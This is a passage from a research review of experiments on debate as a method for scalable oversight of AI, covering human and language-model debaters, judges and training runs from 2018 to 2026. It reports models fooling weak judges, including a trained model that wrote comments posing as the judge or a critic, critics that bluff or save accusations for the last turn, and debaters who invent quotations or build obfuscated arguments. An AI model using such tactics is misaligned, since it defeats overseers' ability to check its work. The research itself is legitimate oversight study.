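The audit makes careless or irrelevant writing an unlikely explanation. The audit is weaker evidence that better debaters would also have failed. The raters were members of the research team, and their scores for the same text differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average, more than the gap between the best and worst kinds of argument. They could also compare the writing only with arguments they thought of themselves.

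The raters noticed that when one option was plainly false, writers on the correct side built their case on facts from the story, while their opponents took facts out of context or lied. This put the opponents at a strong disadvantage. On questions that asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides looked more evenly matched because both answers were partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions make multiple-choice reading comprehension especially hard to debate. Barnes wrote under Bowman's post that she had met a similar difficulty in her own experiments, because people often cannot say which words in a text led them to an inference, and the evidence may consist of ten quotations that each prove little. A single counter-argument would not solve this or the problem of partly defensible answers.

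### The passage in both conditions

In their abstract, Parrish and colleagues conclude that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because judges in both conditions had the story and the opposing writers' quotations. The team did not repeat the earlier condition without quotations, so any benefit from them was part of the baseline. Baseline accuracy was also high, at 81% to 83% of answered questions, compared with about 90% for readers with unlimited time on the hard questions in QuALITY.

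The design also omitted an incentive that the 2018 proposal depends on. The first writers had composed their arguments for a single-turn study, so they had no reason to fear a reply, and nobody answered the counter-arguments. The experiment shows how judges respond to a rebuttal, but it doesn't test whether debaters who expect one might avoid claims that an opponent can easily expose.

Michael and colleagues, who belonged to the same research group, later made a similar point about incentives and added that the judges could not question the writers. They also suspected that judges learned enough from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. They gave the reading limit as 90 seconds for both studies, but judges in the two-turn study had five minutes per judgment, which makes the objection about skimming stronger.

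Later summaries sometimes omit this detail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both studies among experiments in which the judge sees only short verified quotes from the text. This implies that debate failed to help people who knew almost nothing about the story, when the judges could in fact look things up for themselves. When Bowman announced the result, he said his group remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion.

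## Hidden-passage studies that found gains, and the null results inside them

In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who saw only the question, the two options and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. They compared debate with consultancy, and later studies added the unaided baseline. Both are easier to beat than the previous control, a judge who already had the story and the quotations, so the gains that followed do not simply overturn the earlier null results.

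### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The judge first stated how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotes. The judge could ask questions, challenge a claim or demand more evidence, and decided when to stop.

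A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. A probability of 90% scored −0.15 before the penalty, and 10% scored −3.3. The penalty was added because an unlimited debate could eventually reveal the whole story. Judges were paid by the hour, so their scores affected only a leaderboard.

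The team ran 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4. All the judges were human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

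With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). The sample sizes imply a 95% interval for that difference from about 0 to 21 points. Even this interval assumes independent sessions, but the team often ran several debates on the same story and sometimes on the same question. A model that allowed for differences between judges gave a barely significant result (p = 0.0487). The team also started debates in February but didn't add consultancy until June, by which time the judges had months of practice with debates and none with consultants.

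Accuracy in human debates was also high, far above the 50% or so that these judges could have scored unaided. The team estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because debaters who had read the stories sometimes thought the official answer was arguable or wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy seems to have come from making key evidence harder to withhold. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in an error, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges pressed for quotations that supported the other answer, but a consultant could reply that the story contained none. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Yet consultants revealed more of the story than pairs of debaters did, an average of 5.8% per session compared with 3.5%. Judges in debates therefore did better with less of the text, presumably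 because an opponent had chosen part of it.

### GPT-4 in place of the human debaters

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate showed no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The interval for that difference runs from roughly −15 to +11 points, so the true effect could still be an advantage as large as the one found with human debaters. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition.

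The paper's first explanation is that GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it worse at answering its opponent (1.6 against 2.5 on a five-point scale).

The other half of the explanation is that GPT-4 was a poor liar in the control condition, consultancy. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can catch a consultant in a clumsy lie but may never resolve their doubts about an honest one. Consultancy is a demanding test of oversight only if the dishonest consultant is convincing, so with GPT-4 in that role there was little deception for debate to counter. The team acknowledges that safety training may have caused some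 of this weakness and that better prompts might have brought out more skill.

The judges' scores look worse than their accuracies. A judge who reported 50% and stopped at once would score −1, and the average judge scored lower than that in every condition except human debate. A judge with 78% accuracy can score this low because the formula penalizes confident errors heavily. For example, someone who always reports 95% and is right 78% of the time averages −1.01 even before the penalty for continuing. By this measure, GPT-4 debates gave the judges no useful information, even though most verdicts were right.

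### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues obtained the main positive result with language models as debaters. Their debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing simultaneously. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, to keep the transcripts similar in length.

They also put much more work into improving the debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote up to 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive, a method called best-of-16. The copy rated each draft beside a stock reply claiming only that the opponent's answer was better. In one example, two drafts argue that a narrator doesn't see a con man named Gorb as a hero. The copy rated one at over 99.9% and the other at about 95%. The higher-rated draft quotes the narrator refusing to get "bilked" and then telling Gorb goodbye.

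| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the distance between the unaided and full-text baselines, leaving a gap of 17 points. It therefore passes the easier of the two tests that Kenton and colleagues later proposed but fails the harder one. Human judges came closer to full-text accuracy, but Khan and colleagues did not run a full-text condition with them. They instead cited the 89% that readers achieved on QuALITY's hard questions, and expected readers to score higher on the more carefully filtered questions in their own study.

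In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on only 47 questions, spread over debate and consultancy. The 60% for unaided judges comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions. Even in the worst case, where all judges of a given question always agreed and each question therefore counted only once, the 28-point gain would exceed its margin of error of about 22 points. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was also significant, clearly when judges only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and barely when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). On 400 questions with model judges, debate again beat consultancy for every judge model Khan and colleagues tried.

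An early pilot suggests that a better debater model may not fully explain the difference from the 2023 GPT-4 null result. In November 2023, Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-32k, the model that Michael and colleagues had used, without any selection among drafts. Debate still outperformed consultancy, based on 567 human verdicts on 32 questions. The team had not yet equalized transcript lengths. It later did so because longer debates might have explained the advantage, and the advantage persisted. Prompts, sample size, chance and the skill of the model could all explain the earlier null result.

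The other well-known finding is that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is what the theory of debate predicts, and it is the study's strongest evidence that having an opponent matters. However, the better debaters also used more and longer verified quotes, and weaker debaters more often made quotes up. Khan and colleagues thought this was probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's success, so the correlation may reflect skill at quoting as much as skill at arguing.

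### A replication for sixty dollars

Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a project report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the experiment without selecting among drafts. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, with 40 questions per condition. The run took about four hours and cost around $60. The judge answered 16 questions correctly unaided, 33 after a debate and 34 with the full text.

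The gain over the unaided judge is 42.5 points, with an interval of very roughly 23 to 62, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fleming had predicted a gain of at least 20%. The report gives the judge's accuracy with consultancy as 57.5%, but the correct figure is 65%, because the judge was right 39 times out of 40 with a correct consultant and 13 times out of 40 with an incorrect one. This reduces debate's advantage over consultancy from 25 points to 17.5. Debate probably still has an advantage, but the margin of error is about 14 points.

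Fleming ran the original team's published code on the same dataset with the same family of models, so any flaw in the design or the choice of questions would have carried over. The replication is a useful check that the result did not depend on best-of-16 selection, but a weak check on anything else. Accuracy with unselected drafts was 82.5%, higher than the original 76%, but with 40 questions the difference means little and doesn't show that persuasive skill is irrelevant. The one-question gap between debate and full text also can't show that the two are equivalent.

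### More rounds and more questions did not help

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges and found that accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. The 2022 experiments had led people to expect that longer exchanges would make debate work. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed steady in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round.

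Neither debater has seen the other's argument in the opening round, so a judge who decides then has read no rebuttals. If rebuttals accounted for most of the gain from debate, accuracy should rise once the judge reads them. The later experiment with trained debaters found one turn as good as two, which also suggests that rebuttals are not the main source of the gain.

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds anyway, because that was the minimum for a debater to criticise an opponent and then defend itself. They attributed the flat results to the wrong debater becoming relatively more persuasive over time, since the right one often overlooks the best quotations and has nothing new to add. Another appendix in the same paper seems to contradict this, reporting that the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that rated the drafts found the wrong debater's arguments less convincing with each round and the right debater's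 more convincing. It compared each draft with the stock reply, not with what the opponent actually wrote in that round, which may account for the discrepancy, though the paper does not resolve it.

Longer consultancies, however, did improve accuracy. With more questioning, a model judge trusted the consultant less, whether the consultant was right or wrong, and this raised accuracy with wrong consultants by more than it lowered accuracy with right ones. The size of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on when the experimenter ends the consultancy.

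Human judges of debates between models were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Fleming's judge also got three fewer questions right out of 40 in the interactive version, a difference that could easily be chance. Michael and colleagues had suggested that they did better than the 2022 studies partly because their judges could ask questions. These results count against that explanation but do not rule it out, since a skilled human debater may answer a question better than GPT-4-Turbo does.

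This study did not test more rounds with human judges. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first.

### Quotes without arguments

The most telling null result is that the experts' arguments did not help the judge. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge, and compared three versions of the experiment in which experts could give only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate, by a wide margin, with quotes alone.

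In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found the same order with human judges, who did better with the snippets when they didn't also see the written arguments. The agreement gives the finding some support because the two experiments had little in common apart from the dataset. Parrish's judges were hurried crowd workers who could open the story, while the other experiment used a language model that couldn't.

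Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to lying. A debater who may write freely can misdescribe a real line or tell a false story around it. One who can only quote must find lines that suggest the wrong answer on their own, and many wrong answers have few such lines. The same ordering appeared in consultancy, where there was no opponent, so restricting what an adviser can say seems to protect a judge by itself.

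Despite this result, the team kept the arguments in its main experiments because people find them easier to read and because real systems produce prose. The quotes-only test covered just one judge model, and no one knows whether the human judges would have done better without the arguments. They might have, since 81% of those surveyed said they relied mostly on quotes.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a later study that runs debates on the same dataset, argues that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". That is true if a well-chosen quotation counts as an argument. If it doesn't, the quotes-only result suggests that judges rely less on the quality of the arguments than on the quotations.

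### The same method without a hidden text

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on question sets where the judge could see everything the debaters could. GPT-4 played all the roles on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Debate scored lower than GPT-4 answering directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

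For each benchmark, the baseline was the best of four ways of prompting a single model, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Picking the best after seeing the results makes the comparison strict, because the baseline benefits somewhat from luck. That might explain a near miss on one or two benchmarks, but probably not a loss on nine. Khan and colleagues then wondered whether the questions were too easy, since GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of them correctly, so they turned to GPQA, where it scored below 40%. They observed anecdotally that the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case on GPQA, but gave no accuracy figure.

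Debate also did not help when the debaters were more capable than the judge. When Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters, it was no more accurate on tasks such as MMLU than when it answered alone. The team suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Kenton and colleagues did so on a larger scale.

Khan and colleagues also noticed that debaters defending a false answer to an exam question often conceded the point or admitted to an error they had just introduced. Prompting did not fix this. QuALITY's wrong options are easier to defend because a long story usually contains a few lines that seem to support them. The concessions make exam questions a poor test of debate, but they also suggest why debate added so little. A concession shows which answer the debater model would choose on its own, and if the judge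 is the same model, it would probably have chosen that answer anyway.

These were preliminary tests with models from 2023, and they take up only a page or two of the paper. They still matter for interpreting the main result because the same team, using similar methods, found a 28-point gain when it hid a text from the judge and usually a loss when it did not.

### Delivering evidence or refuting lies

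These results suggest that much of the gain in hidden-passage experiments comes from showing the judge the right lines of the story. Judges did best with quotes alone, did not benefit from replies, and gained almost nothing when there was no text to quote. Khan and colleagues blamed poor choice of quotes by the debater with the correct answer in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and failure to answer the opponent in only 26%. If this reading is right, the experiments show that a judge can use passages found for her by two opposing debaters, but give much less evidence about whether she can follow a dispute in which both sides know more than she does and nothing can be looked up.

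A good reply is that the purpose of debate may be to make debaters choose evidence under challenge, in which case it matters little whether they also rebut each other. Consultants had the same stories, the same quotation tool and twice as many words per argument, yet model judges scored only 54% with them. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had been unable to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent solves that problem because they have a strong incentive to quote the missing evidence.

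The reply rebuts the claim that quotes explain everything, because quotes from one side were not enough. But it supports less than the 2018 proposal promised. That proposal relied on a debater exposing a particular false statement, and the one-round results show that judges could do about as well before anyone had exposed anything. The experiments support a narrower claim, that two advocates with opposite goals will together show a judge more of what matters than one advocate will.

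Evidence can also mislead a judge who has to decide what to check. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of an invented continent and debated questions about its history and politics. The judge could not see the description but could ask another model whether the text supported a given claim, and the experimenter varied the number of these checks. The experiment covered 106 questions, with three debates on each.

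With no checks, the dishonest debater won only 1.9% of debates before a judge of the same size and 18.6% before a much smaller one. With two checks, the figures rose to 9.4% and 26.1%. With five, they fell to 5.3% and 23.0%, still higher than with none. The larger judge made no errors with 20 checks, in a test of only 39 debates.

The transcripts suggested two reasons. The smaller judge tended to confirm a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trust the rest of that debater's case. The larger judge more often checked an honest claim and received a wrong or overly literal answer. In one debate it asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute", and the checking model answered no. The correct reply was that the text did not address the point, since it recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute.

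That second problem, a fault in the checker, caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. Even if the three debates on a question always ended alike, the larger judge's rise in errors is too big to be chance, though the smaller judge's could be noise. A more basic weakness is that the experiment had no unaided baseline. A language model wrote the questions and both answers, and some correct answers came with precise figures and reasons, so a judge might have picked them without reading any debate. The 98% accuracy with no verified quotes makes this more likely, because Khan and colleagues found that judges did worst with arguments alone. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that debate works without verification, but better evidence that a few facts chosen by the judge can do harm. In the other studies, debaters' quotations did no harm on average.

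Like the 2022 experiments, these studies did not test judges with quotations chosen by a neutral party, the control needed to separate the two readings. If judges did worse with neutral quotations than with a debate, the case for debate as a way of finding evidence would be much stronger, though only where there is something to quote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its debaters no privileged source, for the related reason that a more capable system differs from its judge in more than what it has read.

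## Progress reports and training runs: uneven gains, 2020 to 2026

The 2018 proposal intended debaters to be trained, but the model debaters described so far were only prompted. The closest early approximation to training came in 2019, when a team at OpenAI had human experts debate and look for tactics that would beat the rules. From 2023, researchers trained language models on judges' verdicts. Training brought gains of a few points, but human and model debaters found ways to win without being right.

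### Human debaters and changing rules

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI experiments in which one expert defended the correct answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who did not know the subject had to choose. The team first planned to show transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with how well they did before seeing anything and after a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped this plan partly because crowd workers rushed. It then switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably.

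The team then replaced the baselines with a target that judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. A debate format can miss this target and still improve on an unaided judge, so a format that "did not work" in 2020 had failed a stricter test than most later studies used. Barnes and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, so their results cannot be compared directly with later ones.

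They tried hiding a text from the judge and letting debaters quote a limited amount of it, but settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. They wanted judges to struggle with unfamiliar concepts. In one puzzle, the judge must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that much water. The judge has all the facts from the start, and the debaters' advantage is understanding those facts.

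In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones to change the subject. So the team imposed a structure. Each debater split an argument into a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate based on its final round.

This made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. In a related puzzle, one debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

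The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its definition. If its answers conflict with the opponent's later ones, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. Copying a model is easy. With human debaters, the team approximated copying by going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate whenever a debater's answer seemed to have shifted.

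### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found another problem, which had no fix. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that nobody can locate the error. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which one. The honest debater can only say that there is a flaw somewhere.

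Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no such factors picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater presents a proof that the quick test works, the dishonest one can likewise say that the proof must contain an error somewhere.

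Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than testing. They worried more about their physics questions, where false arguments looked much like honest ones. Their recipe does not require the debater to know where the error is. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, many of the sub-claims will be false, and with enough false assumptions a debater can defend almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they had studied.

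A judge cannot reliably find a flaw in a long argument by spot checks. If one step in a 200-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing. A sound argument would pass every time, so ten clean checks would raise a judge's confidence in the argument from 50% to only about 51%. Honest arguments could also be long. Two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to side with the honest debater.

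This evidence shows that such arguments are possible in ordinary language, but not how often they would win, and it comes from a small group who invented both the rules and the attacks. It also exposes a gap in the 2018 theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if this power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. Questions about stories are probably less affected, since one verified line of the text can often settle them.

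In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a possible way around the problem. A prover splits a claim into sub-claims, an estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover chooses to examine the one on which the estimator seems most mistaken. No opponent has to find the flawed step. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play this game on QuALITY and report that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or fell into uninformative strategies. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. But both players were copies of a model with only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more capable models could learn the game.

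### Training Claude 2 to debate, 2023

Anthropic used the hidden-passage task again for its first published training runs. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reduced QuALITY questions to two options, trained on 1,586 of them and kept 500 for testing. Fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 served as debater and judge. The debater wrote one argument for each option, with no limit on the number of verified quotes.

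In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan left out replies. The debaters never saw each other's arguments and could only try to anticipate objections.

The judge gave each option a raw score, or logit, and a debater's reward was the score for its own option minus the score for the other one. With z for the scores, the reward for the debater arguing for A was

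r(A) = z(A) − z(B),

and the debater for B received the same amount with the opposite sign. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gives to A over B. A judge who is 88% sure of A therefore gives A's debater a reward of about +2 and B's debater about −2. Radhakrishnan also added a score from a model of human preferences, but further experiments gave similar results without it. Nothing in the rule depends on which answer is correct. In a second version of the experiment, however, the judge trained alongside the debaters by learning to predict the correct answers.

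Judge accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. The unaided baseline judge trained on the same correct answers but stayed near 67%, so the gap grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points.

The 4.6-point rise is the effect of training the judge with known answers, not of training the debaters. Each figure averages over debaters of every strength, from untrained to fully trained, and only the judge changes between them. Known answers would be unavailable for the questions that scalable oversight is meant for, so this training would help there only if the judge's skill transfers from questions that people can check. The estimate is also not very precise. The margin of error would be about 5.3 points if the two judges had each answered a different 500 questions once, but they answered the same questions against many debaters, which narrows the margin by an unknown amount.

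The debaters' Elo ratings, a measure of persuasiveness, rose with training and rose further when Radhakrishnan picked the best of several drafts. But stronger debaters brought no clear rise in judge accuracy, the relationship that mattered most for the 2018 proposal. Khan and colleagues later found that accuracy did rise with debater strength when the debaters were prompted, and Kenton and colleagues saw this in 2024, mainly on reading comprehension. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one had the right answer, although the trained judge handled such mismatches better.

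Radhakrishnan was disappointed but suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show the effect. That explanation became less convincing a year later, when researchers found the effect with a debater of only 8 billion parameters. However, their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was probably more capable than Claude 2.

### Self-play and double consultancy, 2024

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate hidden-passage QuALITY questions. They first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier studies. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat. They did not train the judge on the new debaters' transcripts.

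The debater first imitated existing debates and then learned from its own. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side. Each speech's score, between 0 and 1, was the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, averaged over two continuations for first-round speeches. Training then pushed the model to prefer speech 0 over speech 1 with probability σ(7(r₀ − r₁)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If speech 0 left the judge 80% confident and speech 1 left the judge 60% confident, the target probability of preferring speech 0 was about 80%.

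The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version trained only by imitation. Judge accuracy rose by about four points with debate training. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge was no more accurate with them. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the gain from debate training. A four-point gain on their 433 test questions is about 17 verdicts. Even if training had corrected all 17 and spoiled none, one verdict per question could not produce such a small p-value, so the test must have used more data, such as verdicts from several stages of training. Those extra verdicts reduce the noise on each question but do not show how the gain would vary with other stories.

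The study's most useful contribution to the question of why debate works is its stronger baselines. In double consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, neither sees the other's speeches, and the judge reads both sets together. The judge gets two opposing cases, as in a debate, but no rebuttals. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the two consultants separately and the experimenters average the results.

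| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate scores nine points higher than single consultancy, and seven of those points remain when debaters cannot respond to each other. Considering both sides separately adds four points, and reading them side by side adds three more. Comparing debate with ordinary consultancy, the main control in several earlier studies, therefore overstates the effect of rebuttal, because most of the gain comes from hearing two cases.

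Even debate's remaining two-point advantage may not come from rebuttals. Double consultancy used speeches from models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, whereas the debaters had trained against one. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn ones. Arnesen and colleagues therefore suggest that the remaining advantage comes from training with an opponent, which makes shallow tricks less rewarding.

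The debaters' habits support this. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as the version trained only by imitation, while the consultant quoted less and used its second speech mostly to repeat earlier quotes. Success with the training judge also correlated much more strongly with success with an untrained GPT-4o judge for debaters (0.98) than for consultants (0.51). But Khan and colleagues' better debaters also quoted more than weaker ones, so these gains may again come from evidence rather than argument. The debaters were still clumsy. In one sample transcript, a fully trained debater repeats the words "It's not big, but" dozens of times.

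Questions are split by difficulty according to which answer the imitation-only debater defended when it had a choice. It chose the right answer on 66% of questions, which count as easy, and debate and double consultancy are practically tied on these. On the roughly 147 hard questions, where it chose the wrong answer, the 3.7-point difference amounts to five or six questions, so it could be chance. Still, the debate judge scored 65.7% on the hard questions, where a judge who accepted the debater's choice would score zero.

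In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that debate had made supervisors more accurate but had not yet achieved the real goal of making the models they supervise more accurate. He also thought models were not yet very good at debating or judging, and that a competitive result might take as much human feedback and computing power as companies already put into ordinary training on human ratings.

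### Training the model that gives the answer, 2026

Researchers changed the task in later training runs to meet that goal. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and another copy criticised it, whereas earlier each side had been assigned an answer. A judge then decided whether to accept the solution. Training now succeeded if the proposed solutions became correct more often.

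An early set of runs in 2026 used competition problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic and a weaker Llama model as judge. The solutions improved over training and ended up more accurate than those of a model trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, but less accurate than those of a model rewarded directly for correct answers. When a copy of the Qwen model was the judge, the methods no longer differed clearly in accuracy, because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

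The weak judge, however, got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The ranking of methods is tentative because the comparison used a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into prompts for the debates than for the baseline.

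*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept six times, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution.

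The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments into its solutions that posed as remarks from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained such comments. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers.

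The two-point difference in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on the lasting accuracy. On tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when a model had passed its peak, so they would not know when to stop training the baseline.

This success required a limit on the critic's length, because without one the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. The team believes that debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrain them. Even with a limit, a critic paired with a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer rebut the critic made this judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, but it brought no advantage with the normal judge.

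### Can untrained debaters test a training method?

Supporters of debate can object that most null results come from prompted models, whereas the proposal is about trained ones. The 2026 runs are the best evidence for this objection. At Google DeepMind, debate helped mainly by preventing a decline that appeared only as training went on. An inference-only comparison cannot detect this benefit, because a baseline model that has not trained against the judge has not learned to fool it.

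Training also changes behaviour that prompts seem to determine. Khan and colleagues had dropped exam questions partly because debaters kept conceding when defending a false answer. The DeepMind critic also conceded often early in training, and one of its two prompts told it to confirm correct solutions. By late training, it rarely conceded under either prompt. An untrained debater's concessions are therefore poor evidence of how a trained one will behave.

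Judge accuracy can also be misleading, because a null result on it does not rule out a useful training signal. In the Qwen runs, solutions kept improving after the critic had made the judge reject most correct ones. This could happen because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, it is right only 54.5% of the time on an equal mix, but a correct solution is still ten times more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

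But the objection does not show that debate would have worked in the experiments with null results. Radhakrishnan did train debaters and found no clear link between their strength and the judge's accuracy. Training has also made some problems worse, since critics learned to bluff, overwhelm the judge with text or save an accusation for the last turn. People in the 2020 experiments, who were free to look for winning strategies, discovered obfuscated arguments. Experiments with prompted debaters may therefore make debate look safer than it would be if the debaters were under pressure to win. The objection also barely applies to the 2022 experiments, whose writers were people paid a bonus for winning.

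*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested debate with a method that falls between prompting and training and takes less compute than training. The group had a model write many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that scored best for each side. On 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than selecting on the judge's score alone. Selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no detectable difference. The group considers success in such a test necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

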